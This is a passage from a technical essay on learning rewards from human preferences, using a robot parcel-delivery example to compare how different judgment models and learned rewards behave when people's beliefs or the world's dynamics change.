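Teaching people a choice rule is harder to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change how people express their goals without changing the goals. In the delivery game, they could compare people's answers with a reward that they had taught everyone. In ordinary labelling nobody knows the reward, so nobody can check whether the training clarified people's goals or replaced them with the designer's. Trainees also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those taught regret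 averaged 6.3, while those taught partial return averaged only 4.2. The second group probably gave many of their answers out of obedience, and the learner would treat those answers as preferences.

A designer can reduce this risk by collecting answers under both rules and telling the learner which rule each answer was collected under. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both, but their reason is that the two kinds of answer carry different information.

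Directing people's attention also influences them, though often usefully. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that, when people pay little attention, the information in each label grows with the square of the attention. Someone who pays half as much attention must therefore give about four times as many labels to convey the same amount. If attention also varies from question to question, the standard model can rank the options in the wrong order. The paper recommends helping people notice differences instead of just collecting more labels. Pointing out that a parcel is broken does this, but a designer who points out only the facts in favour of one clip is choosing the answer for them. If nobody complained, that would prove little, since few people noticed when Wu swapped their choices. Wu suggests having people commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which would at least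 make it easier to see when someone else's criteria have replaced theirs.

### When the feared action never happens

Showing people representative runs can correct their beliefs only about things the robot does. If a person wrongly fears the bridge, they teach the robot to take the road, so a representative sample of its trips includes no bridge crossings that could contradict the fear, however long the person watches.

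Economists call this situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players are right about everything that happens but may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently (Levine and Fudenberg, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, 1993). The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, since a person who wrongly trusts a slippery bridge sends the robot across and sees it slide. Psychologists call this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. As *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) explains, people seldom retry an option they underestimate, so the error persists.

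A false belief can last longer when the alternative is good. *The road not taken* describes experiments in which people chose repeatedly between two identical options after an early phase that made one look better. When both options gave a reward only 25% of the time, people kept trying each of them and lost the false impression. When both gave a reward 75% of the time, people tended to settle on their favourite too early and kept the impression to the end. By the same logic, people who wrongly fear the bridge may keep that fear longer if the road works well.

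Somebody therefore has to show the crossing deliberately. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generates artificial behaviour for people to judge, including behaviour that the machine would not produce itself. In three tasks, this taught the reward better than real behaviour did, and in a navigation task the methods limited to real behaviour never succeeded. But the judge in the car-racing task was a program, so that task did not test whether people believe artificial clips. A person who fears the bridge may not believe one, and a generator trained without examples of the bridge may depict it wrongly.

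Real crossings are more convincing, but one is not enough. Someone who expects a slide on three crossings in ten already gives a safe crossing a 70% chance. They would give eight safe crossings in a row only a 6% chance, so seeing that should make them reconsider. If the fear turns out to be justified, some parcels will be lost in the demonstration.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) treats the person's understanding as something that changes with each observation, and plans robot actions that bring it into line with reality as fast as possible. The algorithm needs a model of what the person believes now and how they learn, so it still requires the modelling that correction was supposed to avoid. Eight plain crossings require much less modelling, but the designer must first suspect that people have misjudged the bridge.

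## What does each approach keep and lose when beliefs or the world change?

Showing people safe crossings may end their fear of the bridge, but it does not change a reward that the robot has already learned from their choices. The robot's later behavior depends on what that reward contains. A small version of the parcel example, with new numbers, shows each step.

Each step costs 1 point, delivery earns 10, and falling in the river costs 10. The bridge takes two steps, one to turn onto it and one to drive across, so a delivery that way is worth 8 points. The road takes three steps and is worth 7. The bridge is sound, so the robot should take it. The person shares these goals but believes that the second step on the bridge ends in the river half the time. Once the robot is on the bridge, they expect

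$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1+10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1-10) = -1$$

One step along the road, they expect 8, because two more steps and the delivery remain.

### Two questions for the same person

Suppose a designer asks this person to compare two one-step clips, one ending just after the robot turns onto the bridge and the other just after it turns onto the road. The designer then asks them to compare two whole trips, both ending in a delivery. The table gives each clip's score and the predicted chance that the person picks the bridge.

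| How the person judges | One step: bridge, road | Picks bridge | Whole trip: bridge, road | Picks bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1, −1 | 50% | 8, 7 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return | −2, 7 | 0.01% | 8, 7 | 73% |
| Cumulative advantage, as believed | −9, 0 | 0.01% | −9, 0 | 0.01% |

The score is −9 because the person thinks that the best available plan is worth 7 and that turning onto the bridge leads to −2. Driving across adds nothing to the score because the robot has no better action once it is on the bridge.

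The first question shows whether the person looks past the end of the clip, and the second shows whether they judge outcomes or decisions. The second question cannot identify the exact formula, because the version of regret that counts luck, from *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, also predicts that this person picks the bridge trip 73% of the time.

One answer in favour of the road is weak evidence that a person is judging decisions, because someone who judges outcomes would still pick the road trip 27% of the time. Five independent answers for the road would be much stronger evidence, since someone who judges outcomes would give them only about once in 700 tries. Even then, the designer has to know the person's goal. Someone who trusts the bridge but dislikes having robots on it, by 10 points, would score the whole bridge trip −2 and the whole road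 trip 7. They would give the same answers as someone who fears the bridge and judges decisions.

To tell these cases apart, the designer could add a third comparison, between a safe crossing and a simulated one that ends in the river. Someone who dislikes robots on bridges but judges outcomes would strongly prefer the safe crossing. Someone who judges only decisions would have no preference, because the robot did the same thing in both clips. Few people are likely to be indifferent to a parcel ending up in the river, so most probably judge both outcomes and decisions.

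### Three changes after training

Suppose the robot has learned a reward, and then one of three things happens: the person finds out that the bridge is safe, roadworks add five steps to the road, or the bridge really becomes slippery and half of all crossings end in the river. In each case, the robot knows the current dynamics and plans again with the same reward.

If the person judges decisions and the learner uses advantage as the reward, the surrogate reward is −9 for turning onto the bridge and 0 for every other step on either route. If the person's beliefs were true, it would be −1 for turning onto the road and 0 for every other step. Each cell of the table gives the robot's choice and its true average return. The last row uses the original rewards for steps, deliveries and falls.

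| Learned function | Belief corrected | Road five steps longer | Bridge slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage under the false belief | Road, 7 | Road, 2 | Road, 7 |
| Advantage under true beliefs | Bridge, 8 | Bridge, 8 | Bridge, −2 |
| Separate reward, fully identified | Bridge, 8 | Bridge, 8 | Road, 7 |

Correcting the belief does not help the first robot unless it also gets new choices, and adding a few to the old data is not enough. A person with true beliefs who judges decisions picks the one-step bridge clip 73% of the time, but that clip was almost never picked in the old answers. If the learner pools the two sets, the bridge clip gets a majority only when more than about 68% of the answers are new. It would be better to discard the old answers, or at least to record when each person learned the truth.

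A surrogate that gives 0 to every step along the road reproduces the person's choice between the two original routes, but it omits the penalty for each step and so loses the trade-off behind that choice. If the road gets longer and the new stretch also scores 0, which is the natural extrapolation, the robot would take the road even if it grew to a thousand steps. The person would not want this, even while afraid, because they value the bridge at −2 and would give up on the road once it took more than 12 steps.

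A robot that learned advantage from a person with true beliefs still chooses the right route after the roadworks, but only because they affect the worse route. If they had added five steps to the bridge instead, the bridge would be worth 3 points, and the robot would still prefer it to the road. When the bridge becomes slippery, this robot loses 9 points per trip compared with taking the road. The robot that learned from the fearful person now chooses the right route, but only because the world has changed to match the person's mistaken belief.

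The separate reward works in all three cases because it assigns values to steps, deliveries and accidents, and the robot plans its route from those values. The robot therefore also depends on its model of the world. If the bridge becomes slippery and the model isn't updated, the robot will fall into the river half the time, even with the right reward.

### Pricing an accident that nobody has seen

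The last row of the table assumes that the learner knows the penalty for a fall, but no real clip can show a fall while the bridge is sound. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what different kinds of data cannot determine about the reward, even in unlimited amounts. In their most favourable case for comparisons, people judge clips by partial return with logistic errors and compare every possible pair, including pairs with an empty clip in which nothing happens. They would prefer a step with a reward of −1 to the empty clip 27% of the time, and the learner can recover the −1 from that percentage. These comparisons determine the reward for every transition that can happen in the environment, but not for transitions that cannot happen, such as a fall from a sound bridge.

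A neural network will still produce some number for a fall. *GIFT* (2026), which studies how learned rewards behave in new settings, warns that they may give arbitrary or misleading values to states outside the training data. The effect of a wrong value depends on the chance of a fall, $p$. The bridge is worth $8 - 20p$ points on average, so the robot should switch to the road once $p$ exceeds 5%. A robot whose reward gives a fall 0 points instead of −10 would wait until $p$ exceeds 10%, because it would count only the lost delivery. If half of all crossings fail, that robot would still correctly take the road. But if the network happened to give a fall more than 8 points, the robot would take the bridge even then.

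The person's fear contains information about this missing price. Suppose the learner has worked out from the person's choices that they value being on the bridge at −1, and that a successful crossing is worth 9. If they think a crossing fails with probability $q$, the cost of a fall must be

$$\frac{10}{q} - 10$$

When asked, the person says half of all crossings fail, which gives the correct cost of 10. If they had said one in four, the same value would imply a cost of 30. Marklund and Van Roy's method discards the value function after learning, so it loses this evidence. A method that also models what the person believes about the dynamics can use the evidence, if it gets the person's probabilities right.

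### When a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

Data can leave several things about the reward undetermined, such as the penalty for a fall, without affecting behaviour in the original environment. This ambiguity is harmless there if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policies. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for many common kinds of data, including logistic comparisons and noisily rational demonstrations. But the same rewards may lead to different best policies in a different environment.

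The clearest example is an action with several possible results, such as crossing the slippery bridge. A successful crossing is worth 9 and a fall −11, which average −1. The average is the same if success is worth −11 and a fall 9, or if success is worth 99 and a fall −101. Advantages and noisily rational behaviour depend only on the average, so a learner cannot use either to tell these three rewards apart. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, where $S'$ stands for the next state. If somebody repairs the bridge so that every crossing succeeds, the average becomes 9, −11 or 99, depending on which reward the learner happened to choose.

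Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the dynamics change. If the dynamics of an action in some state differ between the old and new environments, then for any chosen value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives that action that value on average in the new environment. Skalse and Abate later proved a stronger result. Whatever behaviour the learner observes, and however small the change in dynamics, even if it affects only one state, two rewards that fit the behaviour can be as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure allows, ranking policies in nearly opposite orders. The same is true when the discount factor changes, unless the robot's actions never affect what happens next.

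A false belief creates the same problem even when the world does not change. A learner that knew exactly which dynamics this person believed in still could not recover the reward for a safe crossing from the person's advantages, because they reflect only an average over safe crossings and falls. Judgments of finished trips avoid this problem if the person judges outcomes, because a clip of a safe crossing shows only that outcome.

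These theorems describe the worst case, and they depend on how flexible the reward is. Skalse and colleagues explain that redistribution becomes impossible if the reward may depend only on the current state and action, because it then can't assign different values to a success and a fall that follow the same action. Potential shaping can still cause problems if the learner stores the added term as a fixed bonus for an action and that action later leads to a different state. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes this point about learning from demonstrations.

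The two questions about the bridge can produce such a bonus. All four clips start in the same place, so a learner that assumes bootstrapped return can move the person's expectations into the reward. It might give −9 to turning onto the bridge, 10 to driving across and 0 to every step along the road. These add up to 1 for the bridge and 0 for the road, which ranks the routes correctly while the bridge is sound. But if the learner assigns the 10 to the action of driving straight, the robot still expects that reward after the bridge becomes slippery, and takes the bridge.

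The designer could expose the error with one more comparison, between the last step across the bridge and the last step of the road. A person who judges outcomes has no preference, because each step loses 1 point and ends in a delivery. The faulty reward predicts that this person will almost always pick the bridge, because it gives the bridge step 10 points and the road step 0.

Fu and colleagues call advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it depends on the best policy for the training environment. Their algorithm learns a reward and a shaping term together, much as Marklund and Van Roy learn a reward and a value function, and keeps only the reward. They also make that reward depend only on the current state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition, the learned reward gives the correct optimal policy under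 all dynamics. In their tests, an artificial expert supplied the demonstrations and the dynamics then changed considerably. The state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

The parcel example fits the restriction because the reward can be −1 for each place along the way, 10 at the customer's door and −10 in the river. The restriction would not fit a person who also cares how the robot drives, since two robots can pass through the same places, one more carefully than the other.

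### Learning in more than one environment

Another way to find a reward that transfers is to learn in environments with different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity about the reward whenever each rules out some rewards that the other does not. They add that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so a second environment may help more than a second kind of feedback.

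Learning from an expert in two environments may not give a reward that transfers to a third unless the first two differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which an expert prefers one of two states. Actions have no effect on the next state in the first environment and almost none in the second. With perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour, this tiny difference would identify the reward up to a constant. With ordinary data, a learner could infer the exact opposite of the true reward, because the expert looks nearly optimal under that reward too. A machine that used the inferred reward would do very badly in a third environment where actions matter.

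Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much two environments differ, not just whether they do. They prove that data from two sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that works approximately under any dynamics. Data from one environment guarantee transfer only when the dynamics change slightly. This result is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's because the reward depends only on the state and action, which rules out redistribution.

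A designer can also choose the environments in which to collect demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first request demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly pick the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain. The method learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

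These studies used demonstrations, not comparisons, from experts who understand each environment they act in. Changing the real dynamics would reveal much less about a person who expects every bridge to be equally slippery. For comparisons, a simulated slippery bridge might still be useful, because it would let people judge trips that end in a fall. The designer would have to tell people that the bridge in these clips differs from the real one, or the clips could create the same fear that caused the problem.

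### The approaches side by side

The table compares the main approaches on the parcel task. "Kept" means the robot can replan using what it has already learned and the new dynamics. Each entry assumes that people judge in the way the approach requires and that the data identify what the approach is meant to learn.

| Approach | Data needed | Main assumption | What can be read off | Belief corrected | Road longer | Bridge slippery |
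|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Finished trips of different lengths | People count only what they see | Price of each event shown | Kept | Kept | Kept if clips showed falls |
| Advantage used as reward | Clips covering every relevant decision | Beliefs about the dynamics are true and the world stays the same | Best action in each state | New choices needed | New choices needed | New choices needed |
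| Surrogate for expectations, plus a task reward | Answers about which clip is more expected | A designer can write the task reward | How expected each step is | Task reward kept, new answers needed | Task reward kept, new answers needed | Task reward kept, new answers needed |
| Reward with a free value function | Clips with varied starts, some with shared ends | People judge outcomes and prospects | Goal, and how promising each state seems | Kept | Kept | Kept if clips showed falls |
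| Reward with believed dynamics | Varied judgments, ideally with questions about beliefs | A known rule turns beliefs into judgments | Goal, and what the person expects to happen | Goal kept, belief model updated | Kept | Kept if falls were shown or their cost follows from the person's fear |
| Reward with a model of what people noticed | Feedback, plus what people believed had happened | The model of their beliefs is accurate | Value of each feature they believed was present | Kept | Kept | Kept if people ever believed they saw a fall |
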